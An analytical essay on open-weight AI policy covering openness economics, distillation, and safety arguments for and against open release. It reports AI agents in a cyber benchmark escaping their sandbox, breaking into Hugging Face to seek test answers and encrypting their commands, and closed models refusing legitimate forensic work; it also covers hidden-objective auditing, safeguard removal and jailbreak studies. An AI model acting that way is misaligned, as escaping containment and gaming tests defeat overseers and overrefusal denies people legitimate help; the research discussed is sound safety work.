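2. The generalist chooses how open the model will be, ω, from 0 (closed) to 1 (everything public).
3. The specialist decides how much to improve the model, from its initial performance α₀ to a final level α₁. Revenue equals α₁.

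Opening the model costs the generalist some of its revenue share. In return it gains reputation, worth ε per unit of performance, and pays less for hosting, which costs *c* per unit. Its payoff is

(εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − *c*α₁(1 − ω), minus *p* if ω is below θ.

The specialist keeps the rest of the revenue. It pays for fine-tuning, which becomes cheaper as the model becomes more open, and for the part of the hosting that the generalist no longer does:

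(1 − δ(1 − ω))α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)²/ω − *c*α₁ω.

The specialist does best by improving the model by ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − *c*ω)/2, where ω is the model's openness. If α₀ is 1, δ is 0.5 and *c* is 0.01, the improvement is about 3% when openness is 0.1, 19% when it is 0.5 and almost 50% when the model is fully open. Openness helps the specialist because fine-tuning costs less and the specialist keeps more of what it earns.

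The generalist often prefers to stay closed anyway. It will open the model up to the threshold only if the penalty is larger than

θ(α₀ + (δ − ε − *c*)α₁).

If ε is 0.1 and α₁ is 1.2, a threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty above 0.73, and a threshold of 1 requires twice that penalty. A government that adopts a stricter definition of "open" without raising the penalty may therefore get less openness, because developers stop trying to qualify.

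Qiu and colleagues find that the effect of a rule requiring openness depends on how good the initial model is. If the model is weak, a well-chosen rule can leave both companies better off, because the specialist's improvements bring in revenue that the generalist couldn't earn alone. If the model is strong, the generalist could have sold access at a good price, so requiring it to open the model moves money from the generalist to the specialist. When the openness threshold is too high relative to the penalty, the generalist keeps the model closed and pays the penalty, and nobody gains. When the threshold and penalty are both very high, the generalist may not offer the model at all.

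The game also reproduces the familiar pattern of developers openly releasing their weaker models and selling their best ones. Kimi K3 fits this pattern less well because Moonshot openly released it even though it was near the frontier. The game could explain that release only with a large ε, and "reputation" would then have to include all of a developer's indirect gains from a release.

The analysis is seriously limited as evidence on competition because it includes only one generalist. It therefore can't be used to test whether an open release forces other developers to cut prices, the subject of the second premise. It also reduces openness to a single number, assumes particular cost curves and leaves out safety risks. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge these simplifications. The warning about thresholds and penalties is still useful to lawmakers, but the numbers in the game don't correspond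 to fines or revenues in any real market.

### Whether openness needs public money

All three premises depend on somebody continuing to release good models. Tan and colleagues doubt that companies will do so reliably. They argue that ordinary open-source software survives partly because a volunteer with a laptop can use, change and share it. A large AI model, however, needs thousands of chips to train and many more to run. Only a few organisations can pay for these chips, and those organisations can stop releasing models at any time.

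Closed developers also see which answers their customers accept and which they correct, and can train the next model on that information. An open model's developer sees little of this because its users are spread over many hosts and private machines. Tan and colleagues expect closed developers' advantage to compound.

The paper concludes that governments should pay for "public AI", including computing power, data, further training and services that let people use the finished models. It compares an open model to a library where the books are free, but which is so large that visitors can't find one without hiring a guide.

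Public money has already produced open models. BigScience trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer, and European computing grants paid for models in Finnish, Norwegian and other languages. But according to the paper, Europe divided its money among so many projects that none had enough computing power for a frontier model.

The larger problem for the argument is that companies have so far kept releasing strong models without much public support of this kind. Meta became less open, but Moonshot, Z.AI, Nvidia and Amazon released open models in its place. Several people who wrote the paper also work for organisations that promote public AI. The paper's case for public support is strongest for things that companies have little reason to provide, such as complete training data or models for small languages, and weaker for open weights in general, although a few years of releases don't guarantee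 that companies will continue.

### Kimi K3 and the American response

Chinese companies lead in open weights, and some Americans see this as a national problem. The ATOM Project's *Towards fully open models for US research & industry*, a campaign document from August 2025, makes this case using data from Hugging Face. American and Chinese models had each been downloaded about 300 million times by then, but Chinese downloads were growing faster. More than 40% of new language models each month were versions of Alibaba's Qwen, while the share based on Meta's Llama had dropped from almost 50% in late 2024 to 15%.

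The campaign wants several American laboratories to train open models, each with at least 10,000 leading chips. It warns against spreading the money over many small projects, the mistake that Tan and colleagues describe in Europe. Its supporters include the chief executive of Hugging Face and a research director at Nvidia, whose employers would both benefit. By November 2025, the campaign counted roughly 20 laboratories releasing good open models in each of the United States and China, but many of the American models were smaller and had more restrictive licences.

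Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 made the issue urgent. The model ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used composite of benchmarks. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that people had been using the model for only a few hours and that nobody outside Moonshot could inspect the weights yet. Investors and politicians reacted anyway. Shepard (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that policymakers in Washington raised the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI, and that a week later Nvidia, Microsoft and others published their letter, which mentioned neither China nor Moonshot.

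The national argument only partly overlaps with the competition argument. American customers already benefit from Chinese open models. Many use them through hosting companies that keep the data in the United States, according to Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). A strong American open model would give these customers another choice, but a ban on Chinese models would leave them with fewer.

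The ATOM Project gives other reasons to want a domestic alternative. Researchers tend to build on whichever open models are best, so the country that supplies them gains influence over the field. Some firms also worry about hidden backdoors or censored answers in Chinese models. The campaign also compares cheap Chinese releases to dumping, the sale of exports below cost to drive out foreign competitors. If the comparison were right, it would be a strong objection to the second premise, because prices would rise again once the competitors had gone. Other hosts could still sell the already published models cheaply, so the risk is greater for future models, which the surviving developer could keep closed.

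### The dispute over distillation

American developers also complain that some Chinese competitors caught up by training on American models' answers. Anthropic accused operators associated with Alibaba of collecting answers from 28.8 million exchanges. At the list price of Claude Opus 4.8, those answers would have cost about $720,000 if they averaged 1,000 tokens each, while Stanford's AI Index estimated the computing cost of training GPT-4 at about $79 million. The copier still needs a base model and chips of its own, but the answers may save it a great deal of research, which is why closed developers regard the practice as taking their work. If rivals can buy the results this cheaply, investors have less reason to fund the original work.

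Defenders of distillation reply that technology normally advances by learning from existing products. The signatories of the July letter accepted that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" were a legitimate concern, but wanted narrow legal and commercial remedies rather than broad limits on distillation. Closed developers can hardly object in general to learning from other people's work, because they trained their own models on vast amounts of text that others wrote.

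The law is unsettled. US copyright generally does not protect text that a machine produced without a human author, so developers rely heavily on their terms of service. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models. Tan and colleagues call such restrictions commercially understandable but warn that they can hinder independent testing. The restrictions can also limit competition. A company that has used a closed model for years may hold thousands of good answers to its customers' questions, but the terms may stop it from training a replacement on them.

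The two sides of the distillation debate are partly arguing about different conduct. Opening thousands of accounts under false names is wrong whatever one thinks of distillation, and a firm that trains a small model on the outputs of its own large one harms nobody. It is harder to judge a paying customer who trains a model on a provider's outputs and breaks only the rule against competing with that provider.

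The importance of that rule depends on how much of open models' progress comes from distillation, and Taboga notes that its effectiveness and cost are still unresolved. If distillation contributes a lot, the four-month gap partly reflects research that closed developers paid for, and effective enforcement would widen it. Customers would then have fewer good alternatives in the short run, but the leading developers would have a stronger reason to keep investing. If distillation contributes little, enforcement would protect the closed developers' terms without slowing their rivals much.

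## The safety case for open release

The companies behind the July 2026 letter expected open weights to make AI safer as well as cheaper. In the text that Microsoft published, they wrote that openness may be "one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". The Open Secure AI Alliance and the Linux Foundation took the same position three days later. Their statements combine three arguments, and each can be right or wrong without the others:

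- Outsiders who can examine a model find flaws that its developer missed.
- Defenders against cyberattacks need capable models that they can run themselves.
- When everyone depends on a few closed providers, each provider is a single point of failure.

### Outside scrutiny

The premises of the scrutiny argument are that developers overlook flaws in their own models, that outsiders can find more of these flaws if they have the weights, and that somebody then fixes what the outsiders find.

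The first premise is hard to dispute after July 2026. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July, but OpenAI didn't realise until 20 July that its own test had caused the break-in, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). But publishing weights would not have prevented this, because one of the models was an unreleased prototype and outsiders can examine a downloadable model only after its release.

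Outsiders can also examine a closed model if the developer lets them. OpenAI (2026) engaged two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved. But the developer chooses the examiners and decides what they may see.

Whether the second premise holds depends on the kind of flaw. Anyone with an API account can discover that a model gives dangerous answers, but finding out why usually requires the weights. The signatories of the letter gave no example of such a discovery, but researchers have made some. In 2025 Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues studied how a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, may give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. They recorded the numbers that pass between the layers of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 as it runs. Versions fine-tuned on different bad examples shared a similar pattern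 in these numbers, and removing the pattern during the calculation eliminated most of the harmful behaviour. An ordinary API would not have let the researchers record or change those numbers.

In an experiment at Anthropic the same year, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model requests, failed. One team's failure is weak evidence, and the training data, which most open-weight releases leave out, may have helped the other teams more than the weights did. Anthropic also ran the experiment without publishing the model, so researchers can sometimes get the access they need without a public release.

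### The comparison with open-source software

The third premise, that somebody fixes the flaws, gets much of its appeal from open-source software. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) says that between 76% and 99% of commercial codebases contain open-source components, and that such software became widely used because anyone can inspect and repair it.

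The comparison holds best for the software around a model. Harnesses and the programs that load weights or process data are ordinary code, and the July break-in used flaws in such software. NVIDIA similarly says that an agent's safety depends on its permissions, logs and harness as well as its weights. But this supports publishing harnesses and security tools, which a company can do while keeping its model closed.

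The comparison is much weaker for the weights themselves. In ordinary software, a reviewer can read the line that causes a fault, correct it and show everyone the change. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, and a person looking at one sees only a number. Testers can show that a model misbehaves, but they usually can't say which weights are responsible. Developers therefore fix a model mainly by training it further. This changes many weights at once and may alter behaviour that was fine before, so they have to start testing again.

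Models also differ from other software in whether users want to replace old copies. Out-of-date software stays on people's machines too, but its users usually want the repair, because an attacker could use the flaw against them. Someone who uses a model to write attack code benefits from its weak safeguards, and so has reason to keep the old version. When a researcher publishes a way around a model's refusals, the people those refusals were meant to stop won't install the developer's next version, though honest users may.

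Openness doesn't guarantee that anyone will look for flaws. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in an open-source encryption program that much of the web relied on, went unreported for about two years, until 2014. Popular models attract many testers, but an obscure fine-tuned version may attract none. Scrutiny is a good reason to give researchers access to weights but a weaker reason to give everybody access, because the benefit depends on repairs that the people most likely to misuse a model can ignore.

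### The argument from defence

The second argument is about cybersecurity, and it needs four premises:

1. Attackers will have capable AI whether or not responsible developers publish theirs.
2. Defenders need models of comparable capability to keep up.
3. Closed services can't reliably meet that need, because they refuse some defensive work or would see confidential data.
4. Open release helps defenders more than it helps attackers.

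The letter asserts the first two claims, and the Open Secure AI Alliance adds the third. Neither offers much evidence for the fourth, although their conclusion depends on it. The alliance's main example is the Hugging Face break-in, which the letter doesn't mention.

### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI used ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). In each of the benchmark's 898 tasks, an agent has to turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. To find the models' maximum ability, OpenAI weakened their refusals and switched off the filters it uses in its products. The models had no direct internet access and could install software packages only through an intermediary program called Artifactory. They found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and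 used it to reach the internet.

Once online, the models inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions to the test. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the summary of Hugging Face's technical timeline, which describes what the agent did next. It took over an unsecured workspace on another company's platform and used it as a base. It then sent malicious dataset configurations to Hugging Face's data-processing system. One exposed local files containing passwords, and another ran the agent's code on the system. Within 13 hours the agent had administrator privileges, according to Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*. The only customer content it reached was five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test.

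Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion. The staff then had to work out what the agent had done. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company first sent the evidence to leading closed models through their APIs. The evidence consisted of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused "a large part of that work", according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

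The staff switched to Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2, ran it on Hugging Face's machines, and used it to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. This helped them reconstruct the order of the attack, list the passwords and keys it had touched, separate real damage from decoys, and decipher most of the commands the agent had encrypted. Hugging Face says the work took hours instead of days, and that neither the attack data nor the credentials left its systems.

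Some press reports wrongly said that the attacker used GLM-5.2. When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it didn't yet know which model had attacked it and said that it could have been a closed or an open one. OpenAI confirmed five days later that the attacker ran on OpenAI's closed models.

Hugging Face credits its monitoring system with detecting the attack and GLM-5.2 with analysing it. The analysis probably helped the staff decide which credentials to replace, but Hugging Face doesn't say that it would have failed to stop the attack without the model. Other accounts give GLM-5.2 too much credit. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had used it to detect the attack, and NVIDIA says it helped contain the intrusion. The Linux Foundation makes the strongest claim, that the defenders could analyse the attack and repair the damage "only because of" open models.

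### How much one case proves

The case is good evidence for the third premise. A competent company with an urgent and legitimate need asked for help, and the closed models refused much of it. Willison reports that Fable 5 wouldn't even proofread his article about the break-in and passed him to a less capable model. A developer also claimed that Kimi K3 had fixed, for $250, 15 critical security bugs that closed models had refused to work on, but SiliconANGLE (2026) cautions that nobody can judge the comparison without knowing what the work involved.

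Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models and belongs to the alliance that uses its story. Its account is still fairly credible, because the company was admitting to a serious breach and added that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". But its own estimate that GLM-5.2 did in hours what usually takes days limits the claim, since it implies that without the model the company would have had a slower investigation, which can be harmful during an attack, rather than no defence.

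Better access to AI wouldn't have corrected Hugging Face's ordinary security mistakes. Kaspersky points out that the company's defences had blocked repeated attempts over several days, but nobody followed up the alerts. One stored file held 136 keys, and the agent used a single key to register 181 devices without setting off an alarm.

The evidence on the second premise, comparable capability, is mixed. Tom's Hardware reports that GLM-5.2 scored 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, against 85.0 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 84.0 for GPT-5.5. Small differences between models can matter much more on tasks closer to real attacks. Willison quotes results from the ExploitGym paper in which GPT-5.5 completed 120 tasks and its predecessor, GPT-5.4, completed 54. A defender whose model is half a year behind may be able to read an attacker's logs well but still miss the flaw that the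 next attacker finds.

The break-in provides no evidence for the fourth premise. The attacker was a closed model that its developer had deliberately tested without safeguards, so the case can't show how much open weights help criminals. Kaspersky notes that researchers consider existing open models good enough for real attacks with little human supervision. That supports the first premise, since attackers already have AI. But they have it partly because earlier developers published their weights, which is a drawback of open release. The balance between attackers and defenders may also differ between fields, and in biology attackers may have the greater advantage.

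### Vetted access as an alternative

A closed developer can give approved security teams a version of its model that refuses less. OpenAI had been testing this through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme since February 2026, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative*. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face only after the break-in. Anthropic's Project Glasswing similarly gives vetted organisations early access to its cybersecurity models to find and fix flaws.

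| | Ordinary closed service | Vetted access to a closed model | Open-weight model on one's own machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forensic requests | Largely refused in July | Probably accepted | Accepted in July |
| Where the evidence goes | To the provider | To the provider | Nowhere |
| Needed in advance | An account | The provider's approval | Hardware, staff and a tested model |
| Provider can stop misuse | Yes | Yes | No |

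If Hugging Face had joined such a programme in June, a closed model would probably have done most of the analysis, perhaps better than GLM-5.2. The refusals came from the provider's choice of safeguards, which it can change for customers it trusts. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, recommended this approach in CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, saying that closed developers should control who gets which capabilities instead of removing their safeguards.

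Vetting also helps providers tell defenders from attackers. CNA reports that attackers have tricked models by pretending to do defensive work. A model that helped everyone who claimed to be a defender would therefore soon help criminals. Checking a customer's identity beforehand is more reliable than having the model classify the customer from the conversation.

However, vetted access wouldn't have kept the evidence private. Hugging Face's logs contained working credentials, which its staff would have had to remove before sending the logs to a provider. That provider might have been OpenAI, whose models had carried out the attack. Nobody knew this at the time, but an investigator would normally avoid sending evidence to the party responsible.

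Approval also has to come before the emergency, and a small hospital or a foreign ministry may never get it. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident for security managers, wrote in a post for SANS Institute, "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." A local model takes preparation too. Hugging Face had the chips and expertise to start running a large model in the middle of an attack, but most organisations would have to rent one from a host and lose much of the privacy of running it themselves.

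Vetted access would therefore have solved the problem of refusals but not that of confidentiality. It makes sense for a security team that can afford both to arrange access to a strong closed model and keep a tested open one ready. This supports keeping models like GLM-5.2 available, which was already public and slightly behind the best closed ones. It doesn't settle whether developers should publish models that are much better at attacking software, because attackers would get those too.

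### Single points of failure

The third argument is that if hospitals, banks and security teams rely on a few closed AI providers, a problem at one provider affects many of them at once. The letter's signatories say open weights reduce this risk by giving customers an alternative. How well this works depends on whether the problem is an outage, a withdrawal of service or an abuse of power.

Open release can make outages less disruptive. On 10 June 2025, a fault at OpenAI disrupted ChatGPT and the API for more than ten hours. Customers of an open-weight model can keep a second host ready with the same weights, so their software should behave much as before when they switch. If each host is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year, and their failures are independent, both will be down at once 0.0025% of the time, or about 13 minutes a year.

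Failures at different hosts are often not independent. Two hosts may rent machines from the same cloud company, and a fault in one Amazon data-centre region on 20 October 2025 took down many separate services, including the AI search engine Perplexity. A customer can also guard against outages by paying two closed providers, though the second model will give somewhat different answers. Widespread use of one open model also creates a shared weakness, because a trick that defeats one copy will probably work on all the others, whoever hosts them.

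Open weights give the best protection against a model being withdrawn. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*, the US export-control order of 12 June 2026 on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it couldn't practically check the nationality of everyone using a shared service. Three days later, about 100 cybersecurity leaders protested that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. Vetted access wouldn't have helped, since the order also covered approved users who were foreign nationals.

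Open weights give customers less protection against their own government. Semafor reported that in late July the White House was considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models. A bank would probably obey a ban, even though nobody could delete its copy of the model, but a criminal would ignore it.

Abuse of power is harder to demonstrate. A dominant provider could favour its own products, study its customers' confidential requests or cut off companies that compete with it. In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of the direct access to Claude that it had given Windsurf, which made a coding tool, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the company. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Companies may usually choose their customers, so this wasn't clearly an abuse, but Windsurf had only a few days to find capacity elsewhere. An open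 model protects a company in Windsurf's position only to the extent that its users accept the model as a substitute, and many programmers at the time preferred Claude.

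## The safety case against open release

Nobody can take an open-weight model away from a customer, and nobody can take it away from a criminal either. The case against publishing the weights of the most capable models has four premises:

1. A developer can't undo a release.
2. People who have the weights can train the safeguards away.
3. Nobody can monitor how they use the model.
4. Some capabilities help attackers more than defenders.

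The premises about reversal, safeguards and monitoring are largely true of every open-weight model, including those too weak to do serious damage. The developer loses control in each case, but whether people get hurt depends on the balance between attackers and defenders, and on how much the release adds to what attackers can already do.

### Control after a release

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer can ask download sites to remove a model, but people who already have a copy can keep it and pass it on. Meta had this problem in March 2023, when somebody leaked the weights of its first LLaMA model to the public within about a week of Meta offering them only to approved researchers.

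Irreversibility matters mainly because people keep learning about a model after its release. Tests before release cover only the techniques and tools that exist at the time, and somebody may later find a better way to fine-tune the model or connect it to new software. Tse and colleagues therefore say that comparing a model with others at release can't establish how much harm it will eventually cause, and want developers to repeat the evaluation when circumstances change. Because developers can't recall the weights after a repeat evaluation, even though it can warn defenders, a developer unsure about a model has a reason to wait.

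The claim about monitoring is less absolute. A company that specialises in hosting models knows which ones its customers use, so a developer could arrange for it to look for abuse. This could cover a lot of use, since many people use large models through such hosts. But a determined criminal can pick a host that doesn't check, or buy the hardware to run the model themselves.

Strong evidence shows that people can remove safeguards from open-weight models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, reports that fine-tuning has already done this and recovered hazardous information about agents that could cause pandemics. *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. A release could therefore also weaken the safeguards of other developers' closed models.

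### Measuring what a release adds

Marginal risk is a difference between two forecasts:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals try to break into hospital networks 1,000 times a year. They succeed 2% of the time, and each success costs $1 million, so the expected harm is $20 million a year. If a new open model raises their success rate to 2.2%, the expected harm rises to $22 million. The marginal risk is the $2 million increase, even if the criminals use the new model in every attack. If the hospitals' security staff also use the model and bring the success rate down to 1.8%, the marginal risk is minus $2 million, and the release has made hospitals safer.

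The harm without the release is harder to forecast than the harm with it. If another developer would publish an equally capable model six months later, the release only makes the extra harm start six months earlier, which adds $1 million in harm in the first version of the example. But every developer can make this argument about its competitors, and if they all do, none of them will hold back a model.

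Small increases can also add up. If each of ten successive releases raises the attackers' success rate by a tenth, each looks harmless compared with the one before, but together they raise the rate from 2% to about 5.2% and the annual harm from $20 million to $52 million. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) warn about such a series in an OpenAI study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, and advise developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well as the increase from each release.

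### A framework for assessing misuse

Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for estimating the marginal risk of open models. An analyst should:

1. identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources;
2. describe the risk that exists without open models;
3. describe the existing defences;
4. look for evidence that open models add to the risk;
5. ask how easily people could defend against the addition;
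6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied the steps to two kinds of misuse and reached opposite results:

| | Finding software flaws automatically | Making fake sexual images of real people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who does it | Hackers, from individuals to states | Individuals and online groups |
| Risk without open models | Attackers already had free tools for this | Photoshop and face-swapping programs already made it possible |
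| Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws | Online platforms can take images down |
| What open models add | No known case of successful criminal use | Non-experts can target a specific person, with many documented cases |
| New defences | Defenders can use the same models | Hard, since some of the models run on a phone |
| Main assumption | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models that are already public |
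| Marginal risk in early 2024 | Low | Considerable |

The researchers also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six left out or only partly covered some of the steps. They concluded that none of the six could show by itself that open models had increased the risk, though they didn't conclude that the studies were wrong. Some of the 25 researchers worked for companies that publish open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but they still found a considerable risk from image models.

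The framework has held up better than some of the 2024 evidence. For biology, the paper cited two studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over an internet search in finding information for an attack, but the models tested are now far out of date. The framework's creators acknowledge that it doesn't weigh a release's benefits against its risks and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

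### When the open model is near the frontier

The low estimate for software flaws was based on defenders having better tools than attackers. An open frontier model would give both sides the same tool, so the estimate would no longer hold.

The forecast of what attackers could do without the release also depends on how close the model is to the frontier. If an open model is well behind, attackers can already use other open models that are about as good. If it is near the frontier, the only equally capable models are closed, and their providers filter requests and look for abuse. These closed models reduce the marginal risk only to the extent that attackers can get harmful help from them despite those safeguards.

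Let *H* be the extra harm that attackers would cause if they had unrestricted use of a model this capable. Let *q* be the share of that harm they can already cause by tricking or stealing closed models. The release then adds

(1 − *q*) × *H*.

If *H* is $100 million and attackers can already cause 90% of that harm, the release adds $10 million in harm. If they can cause only 20% of it, the release adds $80 million. Better safeguards on closed models therefore increase the marginal risk of publishing an equally capable open one.

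Closed models' safeguards seem to be improving. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises two years of tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's testers got around the safeguards of every system they tried, but the time they needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. This suggests that *q* is falling, but we can't infer its value from these tests because AISI's experts are more skilled than most criminals.

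If an open model is better than any closed one, *q* is zero and the release adds all of *H*. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive precautions for such models, including outside audits before release and continuous monitoring of the effects afterwards.

Estimating *H* is difficult. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three methods: automated tests, attacks by experts posing as adversaries, and human uplift trials. In an uplift trial, one group attempts a task with the model and a control group attempts it without the model. The difference between the groups' results is the closest available measure of marginal risk. The paper describes the whole field as immature, partly because evaluators often don't explain how they ran their tests.

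### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model. Other developers had mostly reported only how often their unmodified models refused harmful requests.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's own training technology to retrain the larger of the two gpt-oss models. One version almost never refused harmful requests but kept its general abilities. They trained others further to be as capable as possible in biology or cyberattacks.

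| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the tests covered | Attack planning, practical laboratory knowledge, errors in experiments | Hacking-competition puzzles, attacks on simulated networks |
| Effect of the extra training | Large gains on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | At most a slight gain, within the margin of error |
| Compared with OpenAI's closed o3 | One point better on one internal test, worse on the rest | Worse on every test |
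| Compared with other open models | Generally the best, by a small margin | Not compared |
| Clearest weakness | Worse than human experts at finding errors in experiments | Solved no simulated network without hints |

The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", its threshold for strict precautions. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss stayed below the threshold even after the hostile training. On most biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as the version whose weights OpenAI published.

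The researchers probably overestimated how much risk gpt-oss added, because they didn't give competing open models the same hostile training. But they used fairly small training datasets and simple tools, so a real attacker might have made gpt-oss more dangerous than they did. OpenAI was also assessing its own product, although the non-profit SecureBio helped with some of the biology tests. The most dangerous versions of gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 on those tests.

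The result doesn't show that a more capable model would be safe to release. OpenAI could call the risk small because gpt-oss was less capable than a closed model that was itself below the threshold, and neither would be true of an open model at the frontier today. Wallace and colleagues expected that if progress continued, even small open models might one day reach "High", and developers would then need new ways to release them safely.

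### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

One such way is to stop a model from learning dangerous material. OpenAI tried a mild form of this with gpt-oss by roughly halving some of the biological data in the model's training data. This had no clear effect, since the model was still about as good at biology as its general ability would predict.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to remove nearly all of the material. They searched every training document for terms associated with biological threats, such as "pathogen", and more than 90% contained too few to need further attention. The strictest version of the filter discarded the rest, while a milder version used a small AI classifier in the last stage of training to keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

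The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and one on all of it. They measured dangerous knowledge with harmless questions on related biology. Many of these were easy to guess. Always choosing the longest of the four answers was right 46% of the time, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder format without options, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects.

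The more important test was whether an attacker could restore the knowledge. Earlier safeguards for open models had failed within a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. The filtered models largely resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid a safeguard the researchers had added to a finished model for comparison.

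This is good evidence that a safeguard can survive a release, but it has four limits:

- The filtered models could still use dangerous information that somebody put in front of them, for instance through a search tool. None of the defences in the study withstood an attack that combined this with fine-tuning.
- The hostile training took only about 17 hours on two chips, so a serious attacker could run it for longer. Good data would be harder to get. The collection of harmless text and questions that the researchers used had cost more than $200,000 to make.
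- The models were small and less capable than other open models of their size, and they weren't trained to follow instructions. Nobody can assume that the same filter would work on a model with a trillion weights.
- Filtering seems to work for precise facts but not for behaviour such as writing abuse. It may also be hard to apply to cyberattacks, because a model that writes good software has already learned much of what it needs to attack it.

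### Modules that a developer can remove

Filtering takes knowledge away from vaccine researchers as well as attackers. A developer could train one model with the knowledge and another without it, but that would mean paying for two large training runs. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a cheaper method called GRAM, which they developed at the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. It works as follows:

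1. Before training, the developer adds a small module to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject.
2. When the model trains on virology, the software updates the weights in the virology modules more often than the general weights, which it sometimes freezes.
3. When the model trains on ordinary text, the software sometimes switches on a random module, so that the model works well with or without it.
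4. After training, the developer can delete the virology modules, and most of the knowledge goes with them.

The researchers scored each model by the fraction of a normal training run an ordinary model would need to predict the same text equally well. A score of 0.5 on virology, for example, means the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model halfway through training.

The researchers first trained a tiny model on children's stories about 48 topics and stored its knowledge of four topics in separate modules. Deleting a module left the model with almost exactly as little knowledge of that topic as a model never trained on it. They then trained a model with 800 million weights on real text, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting modules was nearly as effective as filtering those subjects out of the training data, and the removed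 knowledge was hard to restore through malicious fine-tuning. Knowledge suppressed after training by a rival method was easier to restore.

GRAM even did better than filtering when half of the training data had no labels. A filter lets unlabelled virology papers through. In GRAM, the virology modules still learn the most from these papers, so deleting those modules removes much of what the model learned from the papers.

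A developer could use this method to publish the weights without the virology modules and offer the complete model to approved laboratories. An attacker couldn't switch the modules back on, because the download wouldn't contain them. This would weaken the premise about safeguards more than any refusal training can.

But the method is far from ready for use. The largest model in the study had 5 billion weights, while Amazon's Ergo has 220 times as many. Removal worked better in larger models when each was compared with an ordinary model of the same size, but the larger models still had more knowledge of the deleted subjects than the smaller ones did. The researchers also haven't worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions. Anthropic hasn't used the method in its products and isn't sure it ever will.

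### How far open models trail on cyberattacks

Until such methods work at full scale, defenders' main protection is that open models become dangerous later than closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put the delay at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months AISI had measured for models released between January and September 2025.

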